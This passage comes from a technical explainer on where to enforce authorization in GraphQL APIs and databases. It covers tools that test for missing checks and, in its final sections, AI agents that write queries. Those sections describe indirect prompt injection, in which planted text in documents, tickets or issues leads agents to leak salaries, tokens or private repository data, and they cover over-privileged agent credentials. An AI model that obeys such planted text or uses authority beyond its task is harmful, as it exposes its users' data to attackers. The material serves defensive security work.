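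A check in the router denies Ana her own salary but lets her see the title of the restructuring plan, because the router has her identity, the query and the schema, and no employee or document records.

The coprocessor can query a database, and The Guild, which also makes GraphQL software, recommends `@policy` for rules about who owns a record. But the coprocessor returns only one answer per policy name for the whole request. Even if it looks up everything about Ana, it must give the same `read_salary` answer for every member of Atlas. If she requests Atlas and Borealis in one query under different aliases, a policy on `Project.documents` also gets one answer for both projects.

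The company could add a root field `mySalary` to the schema, which returns only the caller's own salary, and reserve `Employee.salary` for payroll staff. The rule for each field would then be the same for every record, so the router could enforce it. This would not help with documents, because access to a document depends on its project and on whether the company has restricted it.

The router is stricter than necessary when it can't tell which type a field will return. If a field returns an interface and one of the possible types requires a login, the router rejects anonymous queries for the interface's fields, even when every record returned would be public. Callers can avoid this by naming the public type in their query.

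A gateway is still useful for rules that don't depend on the record. It applies them uniformly to services written by different teams, and it keeps requests for forbidden fields from reaching those services. Developers can also run Apollo's rules in a trial mode that reports what the router would have blocked. Apollo GraphQL's *Overview of Authorization in the GraphOS Router* calls this layer "an initial checkpoint" that other layers can reinforce. The services also need their own checks, both for rules about particular records and for requests that bypass the router.

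### The database

With row-level security, the database itself decides which rows each user can see or change. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the company could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE salaries  ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY members_read ON documents FOR SELECT
  USING (project_id IN (SELECT project_id FROM memberships
                        WHERE login = current_user));

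CREATE POLICY managers_only ON documents AS RESTRICTIVE FOR SELECT
  USING (NOT restricted
         OR current_user IN (SELECT login FROM managers));

CREATE POLICY own_salary ON salaries FOR SELECT
  USING (login = current_user);
```

Salaries are in a separate table here because these policies hide whole rows. A policy on the employees table that hid Ben's salary would hide his name too. PostgreSQL can also grant access to individual columns, but such a grant covers every row, so it can't limit employees to their own salaries.

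If the server connects to the database as Ana, it handles her query like this:

1. The server asks for the documents of project `p7`.
2. The database applies both document policies to each row and returns two documents.
3. The server asks for the members of Atlas and gets three names.
4. It asks for their salaries and gets one row, Ana's. It puts `null` in the other two positions.

If the server used an ordinary SQL join to fetch names and salaries in the last step, Ben and Chloe would disappear from the list of members, because such a join drops rows that have no match.

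According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database applies a policy before any conditions in the user's query, except for functions that can't leak information. So if Ana filters the table by a minimum salary, the filter runs only on her row, and the guessing attack from the field-level section fails.

A table with row security turned on but no policies returns no rows to ordinary users. But row security is off by default, so until a developer turns it on, all rows in a new table are open to anyone with ordinary access to the table.

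When a table has several policies, PostgreSQL normally allows a row if any of them allows it. The words `AS RESTRICTIVE` make `managers_only` an additional requirement. Without them, Ana could read the restructuring plan because she is on Atlas, and she could also read every unrestricted Borealis document.

PostgreSQL can test a row before and after a change. If the company wrote an update policy with the same membership condition, Ana could move a document from Atlas to Borealis only if she belonged to both projects. But the database distinguishes only between reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. Approving a colleague's code and correcting a typo may both be changes to a row, so the business logic has to distinguish them.

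Row security leaves a few gaps in the database too. Uniqueness checks ignore it, so if document titles had to be unique, Ana could try to add a "Restructuring plan" and learn from the error that one exists. A policy that reads another table can use outdated information. In PostgreSQL's example, an administrator lowers a user's access and then writes a secret in the same transaction, and a query that user runs at the same time can still return the secret. Database policies also don't protect copies of the data in caches, files or search indexes.

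### Rewriting the query

The idea of changing a query so that it can't return forbidden data dates back to work by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong in 1974. In an example from *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004), Smith is allowed to see only Smith's own record but asks for Jones's salary. The system adds the condition that the name must be Smith, so the query can match only a person named both Jones and Smith, and it returns nothing.

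Oracle's Virtual Private Database works similarly. When someone queries a protected table, the database calls a function that the customer has written. The function returns a condition, such as "the owner is the current user", and the database adds it to the query. Oracle now promotes this for SQL written by language models, which may request a whole table when the user needs only part of it.

Neo4j's library translates each GraphQL query into a single database query and adds the conditions from the schema's directives. Developers therefore write the rule in the schema, and the database applies it.

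### Filtering the answer or refusing the query

Rewriting protects the data but can give the caller a wrong answer. As Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues explain in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, Rizvi and colleagues (2004) distinguished two approaches. In the Truman model, the system answers as if the data the caller may see were the whole database. In the non-Truman model, it either answers the query in full or rejects it. If `Q` is the query, `D` the database and `D_Ana` the part that Ana may read, then:

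```text
Truman model:      reply = Q(D_Ana)
non-Truman model:  reply = Q(D), or a refusal
```

For a list of documents, the filtered reply is usually what people want. For an average salary, it can mislead them:

| Ana's question about Atlas | True answer | Filtered answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average salary? | 83,000 | 72,000 |
| Who earns more than the average? | Ben | Nobody |

Ana earns 11,000 less than the average and has the lowest salary of the three. From the filtered reply, she would conclude that she earns exactly the average and that nobody on the project earns more. The reply reveals no one else's pay, but it looks like an ordinary answer, with no error or `null` to warn her.

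Stonebraker and Wong already considered this problem. One option was to add the access condition only when a query selected particular records, and otherwise return the true average. Byun shows that under this option, someone restricted to the toy department gets the average for the whole company but, oddly, gets the toy department's average if they add a condition that every employee meets.

By default, Apollo's router removes forbidden fields and lists them as errors, but developers can configure it to reject the whole query or hide the removal. Neo4j lets developers choose for each rule between filtering silently and raising an error. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error when a policy would filter a query's results, because a backup with missing rows could be disastrous. The company could use the same setting for averages, although payroll staff would then need an account exempt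 from the policies.

Refusing a query also has drawbacks. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. If the analyst's role lacks access to employees' departments, the database blocks the query. This protects the data, but the analyst gets no answer and isn't told whether a permitted query would have helped.

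The system must also decide which queries to refuse. Rizvi and colleagues' test uses authorized views, which are stored queries that define what a caller may see. A query is valid if the views alone are enough to answer it. If Ana's view contains her own salary, a query for the average of all salaries belonging to Ana is valid, even though it names the full salary table, but a query for the Atlas average is invalid.

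Some queries are valid only when the database contains certain data. The company might let staff see the average for any project with at least five members. Atlas has three, so the system would refuse Ana's query until two more people joined. For such cases, the test considers every database that would look the same through Ana's views, and accepts the query only if the views determine the answer in all of them. The decision therefore depends only on what she can already see, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

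No program can perform this test correctly for every possible query, so practical systems have to refuse some valid queries or support only part of SQL. *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sits between a web application and its database. It forwards a query unchanged if it can prove that the user's views determine the answer, and otherwise blocks it.

Blockaid also uses what the application has already read during the same request. For Atlas, the application would have to look up Ana's membership before requesting the documents. If it requested the documents first, Blockaid would block the query even though she is a member, because the application would not yet have read anything that proves her membership.

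Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on a social network, an online shop and a course management system. Median page loads took 2% to 12% longer when Blockaid could reuse earlier decisions, but up to 236 times as long when it could not. They changed between 19 and 96 lines of code in each application. Writing the policy was harder, and one author spent about a month on the shop's.

Writing the Blockaid policy for the course system exposed two faulty access checks. One hid an unreleased handout on the course page but let students download it from the assignment page. A GraphQL API can have the same kind of gap, where one path to the data is protected and another is not. Blockaid checks only reads, so the application still has to protect writes.

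### One database account for every user

The policies above use `current_user`, the account connected to the database. Most web applications connect with one shared account for all their users, so the database receives the same name, say `directory_app`, whether the request came from Ana or Ben. No salary belongs to `directory_app`, so users couldn't see even their own salaries.

If the account is exempt from row security, it can read everyone's salary. Developers may exempt it deliberately to fix the problem, or it may become exempt by accident, because PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner and an application's account owns any tables it created. Developers can turn off the exemption for owners, but not the one for superusers, the accounts with full control of the database.

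Giving each employee a database account would solve the problem, but it is awkward with thousands of users. Instead, the server commonly stores Ana's identifier in the database connection at the start of each request, and the policies read it from there. The server has to clear it afterwards, or the next request on that connection may run as Ana. This method is unsafe if callers can send their own SQL, because they could use it to change the stored identifier.

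Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a feature of its AlloyDB database for applications whose users share one database account. The application passes the query and the user's identifier separately, and the shared account can read only views that filter by that identifier. The database also restricts what these queries may do. Google Cloud recommends the feature for SQL translated from natural language.

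This kind of restriction is necessary because instructions to the model are not enough. Fei and Yang found that putting the access policy in a language model's prompt did not reliably stop it from writing forbidden SQL.

The application must still supply the right identifier. If it took the identifier from the request, as Beam Living's portal did with email addresses, the database would apply the rules for the wrong person. Chu describes a similar problem with tool servers that don't identify their users, so an intern and the chief technology officer see the same data.

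### One decision per record, or one for many

Checking every record separately can be slow if each check needs its own trip to the database. Suppose a project has 200 documents and 50 members, and each check takes 2 milliseconds:

```text
one trip per record:  250 x 2 ms = 500 ms
one trip per list:      2 x 2 ms =   4 ms
```

A batched trip takes somewhat longer than a single check but avoids most of the delay. The server sends the identifiers of all 200 documents together and requests a decision on whether Ana may read each one, so the restructuring plan stays hidden. The code must match each decision to its document by identifier, because the database may return them in a different order.

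When the policy treats every record in a list alike, as with the notes in a GitLab discussion, making one decision for the whole list is even faster. GitLab's granular token check applies to the project, so GitLab can reuse its result, and ten fields from issues in one project need only one call to the authorization service.

Authorization checks inside the database need no extra round trips, because they run as part of the query that fetches the data. Neo4j gives this as a reason for adding its rules to the database query, since many other approaches to GraphQL authorization cause extra database calls or resolver runs.

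### Choosing between the four places

Business logic is the best place for most of the directory's rules, because it can check the caller, the record and the action together. Row-level security is a valuable second check for salaries and documents, since it still applies when a resolver doesn't call the business logic. A gateway can enforce simple rules about fields, and directives can show reviewers which fields have rules.

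As discussed earlier, two copies of the same rule can come to differ. But if every request has to pass the business logic's check and then the database's, a difference between them is more likely to cause a wrong refusal than a leak.

None of the four can fully control what callers infer from data they are allowed to read. Fei and Yang point out that someone who may see hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary even if the salary column is forbidden.

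| Place | Object-level control | Field-level control | Action control | Inference control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolvers and business logic | Strong, if all code loads records through it | Strong, including "own salary only" | Strong, including actions such as approving a change | Possible, if filters, sorting and totals follow the same rules |
| Schema directives enforced by the server | Strong, if the rule receives the loaded record | Strong for annotated fields | Depends on which actions the library has rules for | Filters and sorting often need separate rules |
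| Gateway | Weak, because it usually lacks the records | Good if the answer is the same for every record | Can block a mutation, but usually can't check the record it would change | Can block risky fields and filters, but not judge what an answer reveals |
| Database | Strong, if it receives the real user's identity | By column for each account; "own salary only" needs a separate table or a view | Limited to reading, adding, changing and deleting rows | Keeps hidden rows out of filters and averages, but callers can still combine permitted values |

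## How missing checks are found

A missing authorization check usually causes no error. If Ana requests a Borealis document and no code checks her access, the server returns it with the same success status as it would for a permitted request. Scanners that look for crashes, error messages or traces of injected code therefore miss the flaw.

Barach (2026), in *AuthProbe*, points out that a request exploiting a missing authorization check is byte-for-byte indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Ben could send the same query as Ana and be entitled to the answer, even though she isn't. A scanner logged in as only one user can't determine which records belong to someone else, so the test needs two accounts.

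Testing for a missing authorization check requires a real record. To test whether Ana can read Ben's document, a tester has to create the document as Ben, take its identifier from the reply, and request it as Ana. A scanner that sends one operation at a time has to guess the identifier, and a wrong guess returns "not found" whether or not the check exists.

### How GraphQLer builds its tests

Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphQLer*, present an open-source tool that automates these steps:

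1. It reads the schema through introspection. If introspection is off, it guesses names from a word list.
2. It labels each mutation as creating, updating or deleting something, based on the verbs in its name and description. If it can't tell, it labels the mutation "unknown".
3. It infers which operations depend on which objects, mainly from the names and types of their identifier arguments. A required argument makes a hard dependency and an optional one a soft dependency.
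4. It combines these dependencies into a graph and follows it to build chains of operations. It stores the records the server returns, so it can use their identifiers in later requests.
5. To test access, it replays a chain with the creating step under one account and the rest under another.

A chain for an app that stores private notes might look like this:

```text
createNote   as Alice  -> the new note's identifier
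getNote      as Bob    -> Alice's note, if the check is missing
```

GraphQLer also builds chains that create a record, delete it and then try to read it. In one test API, `deletePost` only marked a post as deleted, and `getPost` still returned the full post. This chain needs only one account because it tests whether the server still returns a deleted record.

The company directory has no mutations, so GraphQLer couldn't create any records there. Testers would have to put known records in the database first.

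### What GraphQLer found

Tsai and colleagues' 2026 evaluation covers 21 APIs: 11 they class as public, five production services, two applications with known flaws, and three that the team built with deliberate flaws.

All five confirmed object-access flaws were in one of the team's own APIs, a small service for notes and orders. GraphQLer found them in about seven seconds. The four other tools tested found none, but Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the design of those tools doesn't let them build chains of several steps. The result shows that GraphQLer can find the kind of flaw it was built to find, but not how often it would do so in other people's software.

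GraphQLer raised 11 alerts on that API:

| What the alert concerned | Alerts | How the team scored them |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with deliberate flaws | 5 | Correct |
| Object types, which a client can't call as operations | 4 | False, but easy to filter out |
| `myNotes` and `myOrders` | 2 | False |

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 45.5%, or 71.4% after filtering. The team counted `myNotes` and `myOrders` as false alarms, even though both returned Alice's data to Bob, because an analyst would have to decide whether those lists were supposed to be private. If they were, all seven alerts left after filtering were correct.

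GraphQLer reported 11 potential vulnerabilities in the public and production APIs, based on server errors and unexpected disclosures. An analyst still has to examine these findings.

GraphQLer also reached more operations than the other tools. On average, it got at least one successful reply containing data from 85.52% of the operations in the 11 public APIs, some of which the GraphQLer team had built. EvoMaster, which generates API tests automatically, reached 29.29%, and ZAP, a general web security scanner, reached 21.80%. On the largest API, GraphQLer reached only 31.37% of the 459 queries.

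Coverage matters because a tool can't test an operation it can't reach. But Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours their design. Coverage also counts operations rather than paths. In the company directory, three requests that returned a name through `me`, `employee` and `project` would score 100% without requesting a salary or a document.

The comparison with EvoMaster may also become outdated. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an EvoMaster extension with nine ways of recognizing authorization and injection faults. The extension found hundreds of new faults in 52 REST APIs and is on by default in EvoMaster's latest releases.

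### Two flaws in Saleor

The best evidence from software the team didn't write comes from Saleor, the online shop software. NVD's *CVE-2022-39275 Detail* describes how some of its mutations did not properly check what type of record an identifier referred to. One of these mutations could expose the names and email addresses of staff and customers. If the company added a mutation to the directory that expected a document's identifier, a similar flaw might let the mutation accept Ben's employee identifier and load his record.

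Tsai and colleagues installed a version of Saleor with the flaw. GraphQLer identified all four vulnerable mutations and produced the same error codes as those in the security advisory. The team already knew the flaw was there, so this was easier than finding an unknown one.

A later Saleor flaw would be hard to find with newly created records. OSV's *CVE-2026-24136* (2026) describes how people who weren't logged in could read sensitive information through the `order` query. The personal data at risk was in orders created before Saleor 3.2.0, so a tool that created an order and requested it from another account could get a safe reply while the old orders remained exposed. Testers also need records from older versions, with invented personal details.

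This flaw affects six of the seven releases that fixed the 2022 flaw (all but 3.1.24), so a shop could install that fix and still be vulnerable.

### Deriving risky pairs from a model

GraphQLer infers likely dependencies from names. *Taint Analysis for Graph APIs Focusing on Broken Access Control* (Lambers, Sakizloglou and colleagues, 2025) derives them from a formal model. Taint analysis traces sensitive data from where it enters a system to where the system uses it.

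An analyst marks the sensitive types, such as `Repository` in GitHub's API, then writes each operation as a rule with one pattern for what must exist before the operation and another for what exists afterwards. `createRepo` is a source because it adds a repository, and `updateRepo` is a sink because it needs an existing one. Software compares the rules and lists every pair in which a sink can use what a source creates.

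The analyst checks each pair against the access policy and writes tests for it. In a positive test, a caller with enough permissions should succeed, and in a negative test, a caller without them should be refused. If `P` is the decision the policy requires and `P_I` is the decision the server makes, then:

```text
flaw:  P(call, role) differs from P_I(call, role)
```

This definition also counts wrongful refusals as flaws, which a search for leaks would miss.

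Lambers and colleagues applied the method to eight operations on GitHub's repositories, issues and projects. They found six risky pairs of operations. GitHub's documentation covered five, but they found no explicit rule for the sixth, deleting a project after creating it. They wrote 18 tests, and GitHub's server passed all of them, including those for the undocumented rule.

They also reproduced a problem a user had reported on GitHub's forum, involving a field that compares two branches of code. GitHub refused the comparison when an OAuth token lacked the `repo` scope, but allowed it when a fine-grained token lacked the same scope. Testing with two people's accounts but only one type of token would have missed this.

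The static part of the method has a soundness proof. If a flaw lets someone misuse a sensitive record in the call immediately after the one that creates it, the list always includes a matching pair. The list may also include harmless pairs, so the analyst has to review it.

The proof also covers some flaws where other calls come in between, if those calls can be reordered without changing the result or the access decisions. For example, if someone creates a repository, creates a project and then updates the repository, the project's creation can move to the end. But if someone creates a repository, adds an issue and then deletes the issue, the order can't change, so the proof doesn't cover that sequence.

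The guarantee has other limits:

- It concerns the model, which the team translated from GitHub's schema by hand. They left out directives, so a model like theirs would not have revealed the GitLab flaw that let strangers delete projects.
- It covers only records created during the sequence of calls, so it would not cover Saleor's old orders.
- It assumes that API calls don't change anyone's role. If one mutation removed Ana from Atlas and the next call returned an Atlas document, the proof would not apply.

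### Letting a language model write the tests

*PrediQL* (Liu, Marefat and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to write test queries and to judge the replies. The model receives parts of the schema, earlier queries and responses, and the errors from failed attempts. PrediQL chooses among eight prompting strategies, which differ in how deeply they nest queries and whether they reuse argument values that worked before. It gradually favours strategies that get successful replies and reach new parts of the API.

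PrediQL helps with operations whose arguments are hard to guess. On a small API for users and their wallets, GPT-5 Mini reached 19% coverage with a basic prompt and 96% with the full PrediQL system. Across six APIs, PrediQL's coverage averaged 16 percentage points higher than the next-best tool's. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

Coverage figures vary a lot between studies, however. The PrediQL and GraphQLer papers share an author and test some of the same APIs with the same tools:

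| Tool and API | Coverage in Tsai and colleagues | Coverage in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMaster on User Wallet | 25.00% | 61.54% |
| EvoMaster on EHRI | 18.42% | 84.21% |
| ZAP on GraphQLZero | 37.50% | 93.75% |
| GraphQLer on Countries | 100% | 50.00% |

Both papers count successful replies that contain data, so the definitions alone don't seem to explain such large gaps. Different tool versions and settings may explain them. A company choosing a tool should try it on its own API rather than rely on either ranking.

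PrediQL's method has a more basic problem with access checks. It rewards a strategy for successful replies but not for correct refusals, and it doesn't replay queries under a second account. The model that evaluates the replies might flag a password hash, which nobody should receive, but it can't determine from the text of an ordinary project document whether Ana belongs to that project.

The number of vulnerabilities reported also depends heavily on the model. For EHRI, an API for Holocaust research data, DeepSeek R1 reported 3 and GPT-5 Mini reported 26. Liu and colleagues had no list of the API's real flaws to check these against, and they acknowledge that some findings need human confirmation.

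### A test matrix for the directory

If the company has written down its rules, its developers can test them directly. They need accounts that the rules treat differently. Ana and Chloe are both engineers on Atlas, so testing with only those two would not reveal whether outsiders can read Atlas documents. This matrix uses Ana, Ben and a payroll clerk who belongs to no project:

| Data | Path | Ana | Ben | Payroll clerk |
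|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's name | Ben's record | Return | Return | Return |
| Ben's salary | Ben's record | Withhold | Return | Return |
| Ben's salary | Ana's record, then `manager` | Withhold | Return | Return |
| Launch plan | Atlas, then `documents` | Return | Return | Withhold |
| Restructuring plan | Atlas, then `documents` | Withhold | Return | Withhold |
| A Borealis document | Ben's record, then `projects` and `documents` | Withhold | Return | Withhold |

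The matrix contains 18 tests. The server should withhold the data in seven of them and return it in the other eleven. The eleven are necessary because a server that refused every request would pass the other seven.

Suppose the developers check salaries only in the `employee` root field, which refuses to return the salary of the record it fetches. Ana's test in the second row passes, but in the third row she receives 95,500. If the developers check only project membership, her test for the launch plan passes and her test for the restructuring plan fails. If they check membership only in the `project` root field, the test in the last row fails.

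A fuller matrix would have at least one salary test for each of the six fields that lead to an employee, to catch a check missing from any of them. The script should search the whole reply for 95,500, not just a field labelled `salary`, because an alias can change the label.

Even that search would miss the filter attack described earlier, because the salary never appears in the reply. To test for it, the script can act as Ana and request Ben's reports with `minSalary` set to 81,500 and then to 81,501. Chloe earns 81,500, so if her name appears only in the first list, the filter is using a salary that Ana isn't allowed to read.

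Tests of mutations should also check the data afterwards. In GraphQLer's test of `deleteNote`, the team took the reply `{"ok": true}` as confirmation that Bob had deleted Alice's note. A better test would then request the note as Alice, because a server can report success without deleting anything, or return an error after making a change.

### What a test can establish without a written policy

Without the company's rules, a tester can still send every request in the matrix, but doesn't know which replies are correct. If Chloe creates an Atlas document and Ana can read it, a two-account tool may report a leak even though Chloe and Ana share the project. If Ben can read Ana's salary, the tester has found either a flaw or a rule that lets managers see their team's pay. The directory has no such rule, but another company might.

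Barach's AuthProbe, a scanner for REST APIs, avoids this problem by using the API's lists as the policy. It requests each user's list of records and assumes that the user may read everything on it. Then, as that user, it requests records that appear only on another user's list. It reports a leak if the request succeeds and the reply contains a record with the right identifier. Checking the identifier avoids false alarms from error messages sent with a success status.

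The method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of these lists. If `myNotes` gives Bob all of Alice's notes, Barach's method treats them as notes he is allowed to read. If Ana is allowed to read a project document but it is missing from her list, the tool reports a leak when she opens it. Barach tested AuthProbe on a synthetic recruitment API supplied with the tool, where it found every deliberate leak between accounts and raised no false alarms on a secured version.

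A tester can also look for contradictions. If Ana gets `null` for Ben's salary by one path and 95,500 by another, at least one reply is wrong, provided the access rule depends only on the caller and the data. Yazdipour's comparison of GitHub's REST and GraphQL APIs found a discrepancy of this kind. But if the `salary` resolver has no check, every path returns 95,500 and the replies agree. The tester can then recognize the flaw only by knowing that Ana isn't allowed to see Ben's salary.

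## What changes when an AI agent writes the query

A missing authorization check does no harm until a query reaches the unprotected data. A company's own app sends only the few queries its developers wrote, so a gap elsewhere in the schema may stay unused for years. An agent with an open query tool writes new queries for each task, and some of them will reach such gaps. Agents also often have more authority than their tasks need, and text they read while working can redirect them. Better checks alone won't solve these two problems.

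### Ordinary questions that reach unchecked paths

Suppose the `projects` resolver still has the flaw from the section on object-level checks and returns all of Ben's projects to anyone who can reach his record. The app's own queries never go from a manager to the manager's projects. Ana asks her agent what Ben, her manager, is working on. The agent reads the schema, writes a query that goes from Ana to Ben to his projects and their documents, and shows her the titles of the Borealis documents. An attacker could always have sent that query, but now an honest employee sends it through her agent without knowing that anything is wrong.

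Agents can find indirect routes too. If Ana asks whether Chloe earns more than she does, the agent may request Chloe's salary and get `null`. But the schema also lists the `minSalary` filter, so the agent can try this:

```graphql
query {
  me { manager { reports(minSalary: 72001) { name } } }
}
```

If the filter ignores Ana's permissions, the query returns Chloe's name, and the answer is yes. Ana gets that answer without knowing the trick or even that the filter exists.

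*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberate version of this on data agents, which answer questions by writing SQL and code. The researchers gave each agent one broad goal that required protected records and let it plan the queries. The agent could then combine the results of queries that the rules allowed individually. The attack worked in 20% to 40% of tests on four open-source agents, in three of 25 on Google's BigQuery agent and in one of 25 on Databricks Genie.

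Agents also tend to fetch more than the question requires. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. "Check my balance" needs one tool, but an agent might also fetch savings details and past transactions. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, with no attacker present. When requests were precise, the models called almost only the necessary tools, but vague versions of the same requests raised the ratio to 2.7.

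Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a choice between two kinds of error:

```text
r = cost of missing a needed tool / cost of an unnecessary call
call a tool if its chance of being needed > 1 / (1 + r)
```

If missing a needed tool counts as nine times worse than making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. When a request is vague, more tools pass that threshold. The formula fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the models calculate anything like it. Their standard is also strict, since it counts a call as unnecessary whenever the user's literal words didn't require it, and some users would have welcomed the extra information. With an open query tool, an agent with the same habit would probably request extra fields and relationships in each query, and each one adds to the chance of reaching data that lacks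 an authorization check.

Correct object-level and field-level checks solve this problem if the tool server passes Ana's identity to the API. The API would then withhold the Borealis documents and treat Chloe's salary as missing when it applies the filter, whether a person or an agent wrote the query.

### More authority than the task needs

An agent gets its authority from a credential, often either a token with all of its user's permissions or a service account that many users share. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the default as a single identity with full access to every tool and all the data behind it.

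Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined the code and setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. They sorted privileges into reading, writing and administration, then compared what each server requested with what its code did:

| Finding | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a higher class of privilege than its code uses | 207 | 81.5% |
| Requests root, superuser or all privileges | 47 | 18.5% |
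| Contains working database credentials in its code | 46 | 18.1% |

Of the 47 servers in the second row, 31 only read and inserted records. One requested a superuser account to read three metadata tables.

These figures cover the permissions the instructions recommend, and careful administrators may grant less. The comparison also leaves out queries that exist only at runtime, so it may understate what an open query tool needs. Even so, an administrator who follows the instructions will usually give the agent too much access.

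Ma and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on a server they had deployed for read-only reporting but given an administrator's credential. Planted text led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the account had permission, and nothing in the connection showed that the server was meant only to write reports.

For the directory, suppose Ana asks her agent to summarize the Atlas documents, and every object-level and field-level check is correct. What the agent can do still depends on whose identity the checks receive:

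| The agent's request | Shared administrator account | Ana's full token | Ana's rights, limited to reading Atlas documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the launch plan | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read the restructuring plan | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Read Ben's salary | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Read Ana's salary | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Change Ana's email address | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

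When the agent uses the shared account, even perfect checks don't block it from anything. Ana's token limits the agent to her permissions, but those allow much more than it needs to write a summary. Only the setup in the last column limits the agent to its task, because it gives the agent its own identity with narrower permissions.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the failure to a program that holds several kinds of authority and can't determine which one applies to a request.

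*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example that could come from the directory. A user without access to the personnel database asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The agent's account has access, so the agent answers. In the notation used earlier:

```text
policy(user,  read, employee, salary) = refuse
policy(agent, read, employee, salary) = allow
```

The user doesn't have to deceive anyone here. Checking the request against the user's permissions as well as the agent's would stop it.

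Many security researchers also use the term when text from an outsider redirects an agent. The agent then uses its user's authority on the outsider's behalf. Comparing the agent's permissions with the user's doesn't prevent this, because the user is allowed to do what the agent is doing.

### When the text redirects the agent

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions where an agent will read them later, such as a document or support ticket. The model receives this material in the same context as the user's request and has no reliable way to separate data from instructions.

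Suppose the company lets a supplier upload documents to Atlas and read the comments on them. It has also added a mutation, `addComment`.

1. Ana asks her agent to summarize the new Atlas documents. The agent has her full token.
2. The supplier's document contains a passage telling AI assistants to post the reader's salary as a comment.
3. The agent requests Ana's salary. She may read it, so the server returns 72,000.
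4. The agent calls `addComment`. Ana may comment on Atlas documents, so the server saves the comment.
5. The supplier reads it.

Every check worked correctly. The server can verify that the call carries Ana's token and that she has permission to make it, but it can't determine from the call whether she wanted it made.

The narrower identity from the last table would have blocked steps 3 and 4. But if Ana wants the agent to reply to the supplier, it needs permission to comment, and planted text could then make it copy the launch plan into the reply. Narrowing the agent's authority reduces what an attacker can obtain, but whatever the task requires remains exposed.

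Authority can also widen when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One of the messages requests a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment using a valid credential.

### Three conditions for a leak

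This kind of leak requires an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text, and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, although planted text could still make the agent delete or falsify something.

The route by which data can leave is easy to overlook. In the directory, salaries could leave through a comment, an ordinary feature that people wouldn't expect to expose them. The three conditions can also come from different tools, so a read-only directory server may be safe on its own but unsafe when the agent also has a tool that sends email.

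### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and its MCP server lets coding agents query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent in Cursor, a code editor. A developer then asks the agent to list the latest tickets. Following the attacker's instructions, the agent reads a private table of access tokens and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

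The database had row-level security, but the agent connected through a role that was exempt from it. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, called the agent "effectively a backdoor superuser".

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that its server did not bypass row-level security. The second claim is correct in that the database applied the rules for that role, but those rules let the role read everything. An account that could read only support tickets could not have read the tokens. Much of the damage therefore came from excess authority.

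Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any instructions the results contained, and had tested this on weaker models. It conceded that such measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and advised customers never to connect agents directly to production data. Its documentation now also recommends read-only mode, which runs the agent's SQL as a database user that can't write. That would have stopped the agent from copying the tokens into the ticket, but not necessarily from reading them and passing them on through another tool.

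### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed a similar leak that didn't depend on an exempt database role. A user with public and private repositories had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server. An attacker filed an issue containing instructions for the agent on the public repository, where anyone can file one. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and published some of what it found in a pull request on the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

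Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time.

The user had permission to read the private repositories and to open a pull request, so GitHub's permission checks did not block either action. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural and argued that GitHub couldn't fix it through server changes alone. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that Invariant Labs' own product can enforce.

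In August, GitHub (2025) narrowed the problem by changing the server to scan tool calls that involve public repositories and block those that contain secrets such as access tokens. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the moving plan, since neither looks like a token.

In December, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode for public repositories, which hides text from the agent if the person who wrote it lacks permission to change the code. GitHub also began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default, but that filtering can't remove an instruction written in visible English. Lockdown mode can hide such an instruction because it filters by author, but it also hides strangers' ordinary bug reports, which a maintainer may want the agent to read.

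### Flaws in the safeguard

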